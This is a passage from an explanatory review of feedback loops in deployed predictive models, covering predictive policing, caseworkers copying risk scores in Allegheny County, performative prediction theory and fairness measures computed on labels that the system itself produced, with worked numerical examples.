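A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the predictions, and there is little evidence that they do. PredPol advises officers to spend about six minutes an hour in each box. In the city Jabri studied, a district had 24 boxes, so following this advice would occupy 2.4 patrol cars continuously, even with no travel time. The city instead told officers to visit the boxes when they had time between calls.

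It kept no record of where patrol cars went. Jabri points to the rise in shots-fired calls as a sign that officers did visit the boxes. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect, and the same calls can't also be independent evidence of how visits affect records.

The Markup asked 43 agencies for data on officers' visits and other police activity, and nearly all refused to provide the visit data. Plainfield, New Jersey, provided it, and its records showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of PredPol's predictions, although some visits may have gone unrecorded. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that logged visits lasted under a minute at most locations and more than an hour at some.

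Eleven agencies gave The Markup arrest data. In predicted areas, arrest rates were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. If predictions were bringing in officers who then made many additional arrests, the rates should have differed. But we can't tell from this result whether officers ignored the predictions or followed them without arresting more people. Arrest data also leave out crimes that officers recorded without an arrest.

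The Markup's strongest finding is that, across the 38 jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions tended to have more Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and those with the fewest tended to have more white residents. At all 11 agencies with arrest data, the most-targeted neighbourhoods also had more arrests per resident than average, and in Salisbury, Maryland, they had nearly seven times the average.

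A feedback loop would produce this result, but so would a model that only copied existing patterns. The comparison includes no earlier predictions, so it can't show whether the targeting became more concentrated. If officers already spent most of their time in those neighbourhoods, a list that sent them there may have changed little.

### The weakest premise

PredPol seems to fit the premise that nobody discounts extra records. Its formula has no term for the number of patrols, so ten burglaries count the same whether officers visited a box once or a hundred times. The city Jabri studied excluded some offences from the predictions, but only because they were duplicates, had no usable location, or might have happened at any point in a long period. The formula gives older crimes less weight, but it does so equally everywhere, and in the urn model that makes a takeover happen faster.

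An agency can get much of the benefit of discounting by leaving out crimes that officers mostly discover themselves. If it predicts only burglary and car theft, a drug arrest can't cause the model to send the next patrol to the same street. The agency will still send too few patrols to places where victims don't report crimes.

For crimes that victims report, the weakest premise is that patrols increase the number of records. The simulations that produced runaway loops assumed a large increase, but recorded serious crime fell in Jabri's city and in the Los Angeles trial. This is some direct evidence that patrols reduce the number of records. The premise that officers follow the predictions is also doubtful, but mainly because so few agencies have released records of where officers went.

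For drug and traffic offences, it is much more plausible that patrols add records, and the assumptions behind the Oakland simulation are not far-fetched. Even for these offences, the field studies provide only one estimate, for traffic incidents, and its interval includes zero. None of the field studies followed a complete cycle in which patrols produced extra records, the records changed a later prediction, and officers acted on it. Piscataway had thousands of drug predictions and would have been a good place to look, but The Markup could not get data on whether officers there followed the predictions.

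## Labels written by people who have seen the model's score

In many agencies, the label is somebody's judgement. A caseworker decides whether an allegation of neglect is well founded, an officer decides whether to file an incident as an assault, and a doctor decides which diagnosis to enter. If they see the model's score first, some of their labels may repeat it. This judgement route can mislead even an agency that labels every case.

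### A simple model of copying

Suppose a caseworker records the model's yes-or-no answer with probability a, and her own answer otherwise. The model is right in a share m of cases, and she would be right in a share h on her own. If their errors are unrelated, her own answer matches the model's when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

c = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h).

Copied labels always match the model, so the share of labels that agree with it is a + (1 − a)c. The share of labels that are true is am + (1 − a)h. With m and h both at 80%, c is 68%, and the results are:

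| Share copied (a) | Labels that agree with the model | Labels that are true | Model's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

An agency that tests its model against its own files can measure only how often the model agrees with the labels. If caseworkers copied the model half the time after launch, agreement would rise from 68% before launch to 84% a year later. The agency would probably conclude that the model had improved, although neither the model nor the labels had become more accurate. If caseworkers are more accurate than the model, copying makes the labels less accurate while agreement still rises. With h at 90%, copying half the time lowers label accuracy from 90% to 85% and raises agreement from 74% to 87%.

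Copying also makes it harder for retraining to correct the model's mistakes. Take one kind of case that the model gets wrong, and let q be the chance that a caseworker would get it right on her own. Only (1 − a)q of the labels for such cases are then right. A flexible model gives whichever answer most of the labels give, so retraining corrects the mistake only if

q > 1 / (2(1 − a)).

If caseworkers never copy the model, retraining corrects its mistakes when q, the chance that a caseworker is right on her own, is above 50%. If they copy it 20% of the time (a = 0.2), q has to be above 62.5%, and at a = 0.4 it has to be above 83%. Once caseworkers copy half the time or more, retraining corrects nothing, even if every caseworker would have been right on her own. It does no damage either, because copying also protects the model's correct answers from caseworkers' mistakes. The retrained model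 gives the same answers as the old one but gets a better test result.

### Simulated and real hospitals

A model can get worse if people copy only one kind of mistake. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records, in which about 10% of patients died. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the doctor switches to palliative care and the patient dies. The doctor has changed the outcome rather than copied a label, but the simulation only changes the labels of some wrongly flagged survivors from 0 (survived) to 1 (died). It therefore applies equally well to a doctor who copies a wrong diagnosis.

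The model started with a false positive rate of 20%. After each update, the simulated hospital reset the threshold so that the model again flagged 20% of the patients who were recorded as survivors. This makes the problem worse. Suppose doctors copy every false alarm, the hospital uses only its newest records, and the ranking of patients stays the same. Of 100 patients who should have the label 0 (survived), the model flags 20, and these are recorded with the label 1. To flag 20% of the remaining 80, the model has to flag another 16. The true false positive rate is now 36%, and after two more rounds it is 59%, but the hospital measures 20% every time. The bank that Pombal and colleagues simulated was misled in the same way.

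Adam and colleagues' simulations mostly kept the older records. This slowed the increase in a logistic regression's false positive rate, but the rate still kept rising over 50 updates. The model's AUC hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on how the model ranks cases.

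They also updated a model year by year and compared it with one trained only on the first two years. The updated model did much better when its labels were correct, but worse when they included copied false alarms.

The deterioration was slower when doctors copied only 50% to 90% of the model's false alarms into the labels, and when there were many older labels. In one test, the false positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new patients, while the rate for a model trained on 1,000 was still 5% after 440.

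A second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), added data on income and credit risk, and mostly assumed that people copied every false alarm. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the wrong labels. At an initial rate of 10%, flexibility made no clear difference.

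The paper also compared two ways of roughly halving the initial number of wrong labels. In one, people rejected half of the model's false alarms at random. In the other, the developer chose a stricter threshold and people copied all of the model's predictions. Random rejection did less damage over time. The stricter threshold removes only the false alarms closest to the cut-off, so the wrong labels that remain are the ones the model is most confident about.

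Wrong labels of this kind are hard to find afterwards. On the credit data, none of the three detection methods Adam and colleagues tried did better than chance. On the hospital data, a cruder remedy worked best, in which retraining excluded every patient the model had flagged. But according to the 2020 paper, this improved AUC there even without a feedback loop, so it may work less well elsewhere.

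These simulations assume a rate at which doctors follow the model. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025), clinicians at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto were asked about 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients on the wards will deteriorate, and disagreed with 34 of them. The team estimated that each retraining on data from after the launch would lower AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. That estimate concerns alerts that prevent the predicted event, so it can't be used to measure copying.

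### Who sees the score in Allegheny County

An agency can prevent direct copying by hiding the score from the people who decide the label. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score reports of suspected child neglect from 1 to 20. Call screeners and their supervisors use the score to help decide whether to investigate. The assigned investigator and later caseworkers never see it, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

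The training label is whether a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years. The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) calls this outcome "reasonably independent" of the child-welfare system, because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes it as removal by the county. The caseworkers haven't seen the score, so the judge probably can't copy it. But the judge relies partly on evidence the county's caseworkers gathered, so the label depends more on the agency than on the score.

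Screeners use the score to decide which families to investigate, so it can still influence the label through selection. The tool's second version learned only from investigated reports, which made up 45,801 of the 82,211 records.

That version could not have learned from labels that the tool had influenced, because it used referrals from April 2010 to July 2014 and followed the children only until July 2016, the month before launch (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). Labels from later years would come from a different process, even if nobody copied the score. The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) finds that removals after an investigation became significantly less common, and suggests that the tool and the policy changes around it may have contributed.

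Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on removals may predict how the system responds rather than whether a child is in danger, so they compared the scores with records from a children's hospital. The odds of treatment for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for children with high-risk referrals as for other children. As a check, they repeated the comparison for cancer, which the score should not predict, and found an odds ratio of 1.23 that was not statistically significant. They conclude that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries.

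This conclusion is too strong. Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer and 1.60 for abusive injury, both statistically significant. Some of the link between scores and hospital visits may therefore reflect something other than abuse, such as how often a family uses the hospital. Hospital records are still useful because they come from outside the child-welfare system.

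### How often screeners overrode the score

The copying model assumes that people follow the score whether or not it is right. But they may reject it mainly when it is wrong, in which case their labels would be better than the copying model predicts. Researchers could check this in Allegheny County because a technical fault had, for some time, made the tool compute some of its inputs wrongly, often as zero, and show screeners wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores that the tool should have shown, using data on 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

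The screeners did respond to the tool. The share of all reports they sent for investigation stayed at around 45%. Among those that deserved a "mandatory" investigation flag, the share rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. In the copying model, this would mean

a = (0.71 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.31.

If the county had used screeners' decisions as its labels, retraining would have corrected a mistake only where an unaided screener had more than a 72% chance of deciding correctly. The true share of copying may have been higher, because the fault hid the flag in some of these cases.

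Screeners also rejected many recommendations. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory, although they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. They investigated 57% of the reports flagged because of the fault. The difference was larger when the tool showed a score that was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

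There is some independent evidence that these were good decisions. Among the investigated reports in that range, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) points out that the people who later decided whether to open a case had not seen the score.

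This is good evidence that experienced staff can catch errors in a model's inputs, but weaker evidence that they can catch errors in the model itself. The screeners could look up the correct records in the county's database, and De-Arteaga and colleagues judged most of the screeners' decisions against the score the same model would have given with the correct inputs. If the model was wrong about some kind of family even with correct inputs, agreeing with its mistake would count as a success. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

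The design of the software may also affect how much people copy the model's score. For reports with the highest scores, the county's system now selects "investigate" by default if a child under 16 lives in the household. Supervisors regularly override this default. According to the department's 2024 review, some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree.

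Copying the model's score may change the labels of some groups more than others. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, though the estimates were imprecise. If those decisions became training labels, they would differ from the labels the same workers would have given without the algorithm.

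### When the model's outputs become the labels

In some systems, nobody reviews the label. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) considers people who post photos online with tags that a model generated, and the next version of the model learns from those photos. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k, and all of them join the training data.

Taori and Hashimoto ask when a bias, such as the share of people a model tags as female, will stay bounded. Their condition is called uniform faithfulness. A training method meets it with error δ if the bias in the model's outputs is always within δ of the bias in its training data, whatever labels those data contain. If δ also doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, the model's bias never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

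δ(m + k) / m.

Let b be the model's excess bias once it has stopped changing. A share k/(m + k) of the new labels carries that excess, and training can add at most δ, so b is at most bk/(m + k) + δ. Solving for b gives the formula. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half the labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%, and there is no limit if it supplies all of them. In the copying model, the limit is δ/(1 − a), provided that people copy at random.

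A model can be as accurate as possible and still have a large δ. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. The most accurate model labels everyone a nurse and is right 67% of the time. If photos labeled by this model are added until the dataset doubles, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that assigned "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would keep the share at 67%, but it would be right only 56% of the time. That 11-point loss of accuracy is serious if each label is a decision about a person.

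Taori and Hashimoto tested the formula on real models. In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the model supplied 80% of new labels, and the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds. Accuracy improved because the dataset grew tenfold. The results were worse for photos of activities that the dataset associated with women. People had labelled 70% of the subjects as female, but the first model labelled 90% as female, so δ was about 20 points and the formula gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the share the model labelled as female was 97%. It reached 95% even when people supplied half the labels.

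Wyllie and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which each classifier learns only from the previous one's labels. On images of digits, with colour standing in for group membership, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds widened. On a dataset of faces, accuracy fell from 57% to chance level within ten generations. But when they scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared nearly 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair, which matches the prediction in the last row of the copying table.

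In other experiments, the training images also came from a chain of generative models. One group disappeared from the generated celebrity faces, and it was hard to predict which groups would dominate in each dataset. An agency doesn't usually train on generated cases, so the experiments with classifiers alone are closer to its situation. Using real data for half of the training set slowed the decline.

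### Testing whether labels are independent enough

Agreement rates alone can't show whether people are copying. Two people who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 90% of cases even if neither saw the other's answers. Frequent overrides don't prove independence either, because a caseworker might override the model at random.

A better test is to hide the score for some cases chosen at random. Among cases that the model flags, let L1 be the share that get a positive label when the score is visible, and L0 the share when it is hidden. The copying model then gives

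a = (L1 − L0) / (1 − L0).

This test may need far fewer cases than the takeaway experiment, which would have taken the inspectors five years. If the shares were 71% and 58%, as in Allegheny County, the same formula gives about 104 flagged cases per group, though a good chance of detecting the effect would require roughly twice that. The county received 15,768 referrals in 2017, so it could collect enough flagged cases fairly quickly.

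Some agencies won't want to hide a score that might protect a child or a patient. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest that, for a random share of patients, clinicians give their opinion before they see the prediction and again immediately afterwards, so nobody has to go without the prediction. Comparing the two opinions may understate how often clinicians copy the prediction in everyday work, because people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to change it.

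Both tests measure whether the labels are independent of the score, but independent labels can still be wrong. To check whether the labels are correct, the agency needs evidence from another source, such as the hospital records in Allegheny County.

An agency can tolerate less copying of the model's answers on harder cases. If caseworkers would be right 90% of the time without the model, retraining can correct the model's mistakes as long as caseworkers copy less than 44% of labels. If they would be right only 60% of the time, the limit is about 17%. People may copy most when they are unsure, so an agency should measure copying separately for its hardest cases.

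## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A label can be accurate and independent of the score and still cause errors in the next model. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra help. If the help works, the district's records will show that pupils like these usually graduate. The records are correct, but they describe pupils who got help. A model trained on these records may therefore rate similar pupils as not needing help.

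*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the schools as an example of "outcome performativity", in which predictions change what happens to people but not their recorded features. This is the intervention route alone, with no missing or copied labels.

### Advisory visits in two groups

Suppose an agency oversees two groups of premises. In both, 40% would be in violation at the end of the year if the agency left them alone. During the year it makes advisory visits to a share p of each group, where p is the group's score, and it picks the premises by lot. A visit lowers the chance of a violation by a fraction k. In December, inspectors check every premises and miss nothing. The violation rate they find is

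(1 − p) × 0.4 + p × 0.4(1 − k) = 0.4(1 − kp),

and the agency uses this as next year's score.

In the first group a visit prevents every violation (k = 1), and in the second it prevents half of them (k = 0.5). Both groups start with a score of 0.4, which the agency learned before it made any visits.

| Year | Score, first group (k = 1) | Score, second group (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
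| 2 | 0.240 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.278 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.289 | 0.333 |
| Long run | 0.286 | 0.333 |

In year 1, 40% of the first group get a visit and the violation rate falls to 24%. The agency takes this as a sign of lower risk and visits only 24% in year 2, so the rate goes back up to 30.4%. The swings get smaller every year. A score stops changing once p = 0.4(1 − kp), which gives

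p = 0.4 / (1 + 0.4k),

or 0.29 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. These scores match what the inspectors find. As estimates of the risk without a visit they are too low in both groups, and they wrongly suggest that the second group is riskier.

They also misdirect visits, sending fewer to the first group because visits prevent more violations there. With 1,000 premises in each group, the first gets 286 visits a year and the second gets 333, although 100 visits prevent 40 violations in the first group and only 20 in the second.

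### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory. It relies mainly on the distribution map, a function that takes a model and returns the distribution of cases and outcomes that using the model would produce. In the example, the model is a single number, p, and the map returns a group in which a share 0.4(1 − kp) of the premises are in violation. The map never changes, so using the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

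Perdomo and colleagues call retraining "repeated risk minimization", where risk means average loss. In each round, the developer fits the model with the lowest average loss on the data the previous model produced. A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce.

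These can be different models. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), the first group's average loss is

0.4 − 1.2p + 1.8p².

The expected squared error is lowest at p = 0.333, where it is 0.200, compared with 0.204 at the stable score of 0.286. The optimal model predicts that 33% of premises will be in violation when only 27% will be. It overstates the risk because a higher score brings more visits, which reduce violations, and violations are easier to predict when they are rare. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning.

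The same thing happens when a prediction is self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model's predicted probability of heads is ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, these values are 0.125 and 0.167. The optimal model again exaggerates, this time because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased.

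Neither kind of model is designed to reduce violations. In the first group, giving every premises a score of 1 would lead to a visit to each one and prevent every violation, but the model would have the worst possible loss because it would predict a violation everywhere and none would occur. An agency that wants fewer violations has to include that aim in the loss.

The agency can easily check whether a model is stable by fitting a new model to its current data and seeing whether the result differs. It would need to know what data every other model would have produced to check whether the model is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since no other model would fit the data they produce better.

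### When retraining settles down

The worry that publishing a forecast might make it wrong is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made accurate economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that some forecast must still come true as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis. An unbroken line from the left side to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

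This shows that a stable score exists, but not that retraining will find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will if

εβ / γ < 1.

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The paper measures this movement with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. The smoothness, β, is how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, which the training procedure uses to adjust the parameters. The convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less a small change in the data moves that point.

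Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the visits example, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.4k, so the factor is 0.4 in the first group, where k is 1. After five rounds, about 1% of the original distance is left.

The distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss itself changes with the data. In the first group, this bound is 0.4 but the actual distance is about 0.05, so the bound can be very loose.

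Retraining can fail to settle on a stable score if the response to predictions is too strong. Suppose that news of the visits spreads and each one also prevents violations next door, so that k is 2.5. A score of 0.4 then leads to enough visits to prevent every violation. The next score is 0, so the agency makes no visits and the violation rate returns to 40%. The scores alternate between 0.4 and 0 forever, although a score of 0.2 would be stable. Here εβ/γ is exactly 1.

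In this case, fitting the model to the last two years of data together would make the scores settle at 0.2. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows more generally that reusing data from earlier models makes retraining converge faster and on a broader class of problems.

Thresholds cause a different problem because they can leave no stable score. Suppose a group's rate is 40% without visits, visits halve the risk, and the agency visits every premises in the group if the score is at least 0.3. A score of 0.4 leads to visits and a rate of 20%, while a score of 0.2 leads to no visits and a rate of 40%, so no score matches the rate that follows. Valdrighi and colleagues note that thresholds can break the sensitivity condition and that few researchers have studied this. The gap matters because agencies with limited staff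 nearly always use a threshold.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) handles sudden jumps by allowing random predictions. In the threshold example, the agency could give each premises a score just below or just above 0.3, with equal chances. Half would get a visit and have a 20% violation rate, and the unvisited half would have a 40% rate, so about 30% would be in violation overall, as predicted. The paper proves that a developer can always efficiently find predictions that, on average, match the outcomes they cause.

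All these results depend on assumptions about the distribution map that an agency would have trouble checking. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has measured such a map by deploying several models and recording what followed. Experiments in this field usually take real data and add a formula for how people respond. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for this setting, which should help once someone has data from real deployments.

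The theory also assumes that people finish responding to a model before it is retrained. Drivers may adapt to a new navigation app within hours, but loan applicants can take years to learn what improves their chances under a lender's model. In a newer version of the theory, the data can depend on past data as well as on the model. But if the only way to learn how people respond is to wait for them to do so in the real world, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

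### Deterrence against detection

In the visits example, a high score leads to more visits, fewer violations and a lower score next time. But when an agency learns from what officials record, a high score can lead to an even higher one, because officials notice more when they pay more attention.

Suppose a police force doubles its patrols in a district. One patrol has a 10% chance of noticing an offence and two have a 19% chance, as in the earlier example. Residents also report some offences, independently of what the patrols notice. Recorded offences equal true offences times the detection rate, so they rise unless deterrence reduces true offences by more than the figure in the last column.

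| Offences residents report | Detection rate, one patrol | Detection rate, two patrols | Fall in offences that cancels the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 47% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 35.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 8% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 83.8% | 2% |

Detection easily outweighs deterrence for offences that only officers discover, because extra patrols would have to prevent nearly half of them to keep the recorded number from rising. For offences that residents usually report, even weak deterrence lowers the recorded number. Jabri's field estimates fit this pattern.

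The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. Suppose a district's recorded rate is a + sp, where a is the rate at a score of zero and s is the change for each unit of score. If s is between −1 and 1, retraining settles at a / (1 − s). With s = −0.5, differences between districts shrink to two-thirds of their original size. With s = 0.5 they double, but then they stop growing. If s is 1 or more, the scores keep rising until the force runs out of patrols. (Unlike the urn model, this leaves out the competition between districts for a fixed number of patrols.)

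Deterrence dampens the feedback loop but doesn't make the crime records accurate. A district where patrols prevent a lot of crime will look safer than it would be without them, and if the police move those patrols elsewhere for that reason, crime will return.

### Stable models that are inaccurate or unfair

A model can stop changing under retraining and still be the worst one available, so an agency could be misled if it takes stability as a sign of accuracy. Suppose a forecast were entirely self-fulfilling, so that the event happened with whatever probability the model gave. A model that gave everyone 50% would be perfectly calibrated, and retraining would not change it, but its average squared error would be 0.25, the highest of any model. A model that gave everyone 0% would have no error. Perdomo proves more generally that predictions can pass every calibration test, explain none of the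 variation in outcomes, and still do worse than all the alternatives. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining alone leads to such a model. When εβ/γ is between ½ and 1, retraining converges to the model with the highest average loss on the data its own predictions produce.

A retrained model can also end up accepting almost everyone. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study a college that retrains partly on applicants its own model has labelled, while new applicants improve just enough to get in. The share of applicants the college accepts rises every year, and approaches 100% if human-labelled examples are rare enough. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall after the first year, because easier admission gives them less reason to improve.

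*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows with two small examples that stable models can treat groups very differently. In the first, the model is a single number used for everyone, but 70% of users need it to be 1 and 30% need it to be 0. The best compromise is 0.7, which suits the majority better, so some of the minority leave. Retraining on the remaining users moves the number closer to 1, and more of the minority leave. At the stable point the minority has gone and the model makes no errors, so a developer who looked only at the final users would think it was ideal.

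In the second example, nobody leaves. Both groups are equally qualified, but one can raise its scores much more than the other. In response, the model's cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Its accuracy is then 100% for the first group and 88% for the second, and all of its errors are rejections of qualified people because they couldn't inflate their scores.

Adding a fairness term to the training doesn't always help, because it can stop the model from settling. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a standard method that puts more weight on the worse-served group makes the model alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, because each correction makes the other group the worse-served one. They propose a penalty on each group's squared loss and prove that retraining with it converges if the feedback is weak enough. A stronger penalty lowers that limit, so an agency that wants a fairer stable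 model can tolerate less feedback.

Feedback also affects whether the usual fairness criteria can all be met at once. They conflict when groups have different violation rates. In the visits example, the two groups start with the same rate, and retraining creates the conflict by making their rates differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses the same effect in reverse, choosing incentives for each group so that the groups end up with identical error rates and predictive values. In the visits example, the agency could equalise the violation rates by visiting twice as large a share of the second group at any given score. This openly treats the groups differently, which the paper presents as a trade-off that earlier proposals had left implicit.

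### Predicting the outcome without an intervention

An agency can avoid much of this by predicting something that its own actions don't change. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, propose predicting counterfactual outcomes, such as whether a premises would be in violation if it got no visit. They write the observed rate as

(1 − π) × μ0 + π × μ1,

where π is the chance of an intervention, μ0 is the risk without one and μ1 is the risk with one. A new model changes π, and the observed rate changes with it, even if the cases are the same as before. Mishler and Dalmasso call this a concept shift. But μ0 and μ1 stay where they were, so a model of μ0 is still right after people start to use it.

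In the visits example, the agency could easily have estimated μ0 in any year by leaving out the visited premises. At the stable scores, 714 premises in the first group get no visit, and 286 of them are in violation. In the second group, 667 get no visit, and 267 of them are in violation. Both rates are 40%, which is the correct value.

This works because the agency chose premises at random. Suppose instead that its staff choose which to visit from 1,000 premises with identical files. Half have a new owner, which the files don't record. Without a visit, 60% of these would have a violation, compared with 20% of the rest. If staff make 300 visits, all to premises with new owners, 700 premises remain: 200 with new owners, where there are 120 violations, and 500 others, where there are 100. From these 700, the agency would estimate the risk without a visit at 31%, when it is really 40% across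 all 1,000. The estimate falls further below the true risk as staff get better at finding the premises that need help.

Mishler and Dalmasso use the letter U for such unrecorded reasons. They require that, among cases with the same features and the same U, the decision is unrelated to what would have happened with or without the intervention. An agency can use this only if U is on file or doesn't affect the outcome, and it can't check from its data whether that is true. Selective labels require essentially the same condition, but for cases with a label instead of cases without an intervention. The agency also needs some untreated cases of every kind, just as it needed some labelled ones.

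The method also assumes that helping one case doesn't affect another. The assumption fails if news of a visit makes the neighbours clean up, or if a school with a fixed budget helps one pupil by giving less to another.

Mishler and Dalmasso say that predicting counterfactual outcomes avoids the need for retraining. This follows from their assumption that the population and its response to each decision stay the same. If owners learn to look safe on paper, or a new law changes what counts as a violation, μ0 changes and the agency has to refit the model.

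An agency needs more than a perfect estimate of μ0 to decide where to send staff. In the example, both groups would score 0.4 and get equal numbers of visits, although each visit prevents twice as many violations in the first group. To account for this difference, the agency also has to estimate μ1, which requires the same assumptions about how staff chose the premises they visited.

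## Fairness measures computed on labels the system produced

An agency testing whether its model treats two groups alike usually takes the labels from its own files. If an earlier version of the model influenced those labels, the new model can pass the test and still miss far more violators in one group than in the other.

### A test that passes on the records

Suppose an agency oversees two groups of 1,000 premises, with 100 violators in each. For years the agency used an earlier model that directed most inspectors to group A, so inspectors have detected 60% of the violators there and 20% in group B. Every premises without a recorded violation is labeled compliant in the database. A new model flags half of the recorded violators in each group and 5% of the other premises.

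| | Group A | Flagged | Group B | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded violators | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Unrecorded violators | 40 | 2 | 80 | 4 |
| Compliant | 900 | 45 | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 77 | 1,000 | 59 |

Equalized odds holds exactly on the records, with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. But the model flags 32% of the true violators in group A and only 14% in group B.

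Let d be a group's detection rate, T the share of recorded violators the model flags, and F the share of everyone else it flags. The share of true violators flagged is dT + (1 − d)F, so the gap between the groups is

(dA − dB)(T − F) = 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

A model that better identifies recorded violators has a larger T − F and therefore a wider gap. If the detection rates changed to 80% and 10%, the gap would grow to about 32 percentage points, and the model would still pass the test.

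This calculation assumes that flags depend only on the recorded label, so an unrecorded violator is no more likely to be flagged than a compliant business. That is probably too pessimistic, since unrecorded violators often resemble recorded ones. If the model flags half of the unrecorded violators, as it does the recorded ones, it catches 50% of true violators in both groups. But 27 of the 77 flags in A and 9 of the 59 in B then fall on compliant businesses, so the false positive rates are 3% and 1%.

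Equalized odds fails here no matter which cases in each group are flagged. If two groups have the same number of violators, equal true and false positive rates require the same number of flags, but these groups have 77 and 59.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments on the same kind of error, in which the researchers changed some of one group's positive labels to negative in the training data. This harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did, and changing even a small share of the labels could have a sizable effect. The researchers could measure the harm against the original labels because they altered only the training set, but an agency has no original labels to compare against.

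### What each criterion needs from the labels

The example gives these results for the measures behind the usual criteria:

| Measure | On the records, A and B | In truth, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all premises flagged | 7.7%, 5.9% | 7.7%, 5.9% |
| Share of violators flagged | 50%, 50% | 32%, 14% |
| Share of compliant premises flagged | 5%, 5% | 5%, 5% |
| Share of flagged premises in violation | 39%, 17% | 42%, 24% |
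| Share of unflagged premises in violation | 3.3%, 1.1% | 7.4%, 9.1% |

Demographic parity needs no labels, so the first row is right whatever the inspectors wrote down.

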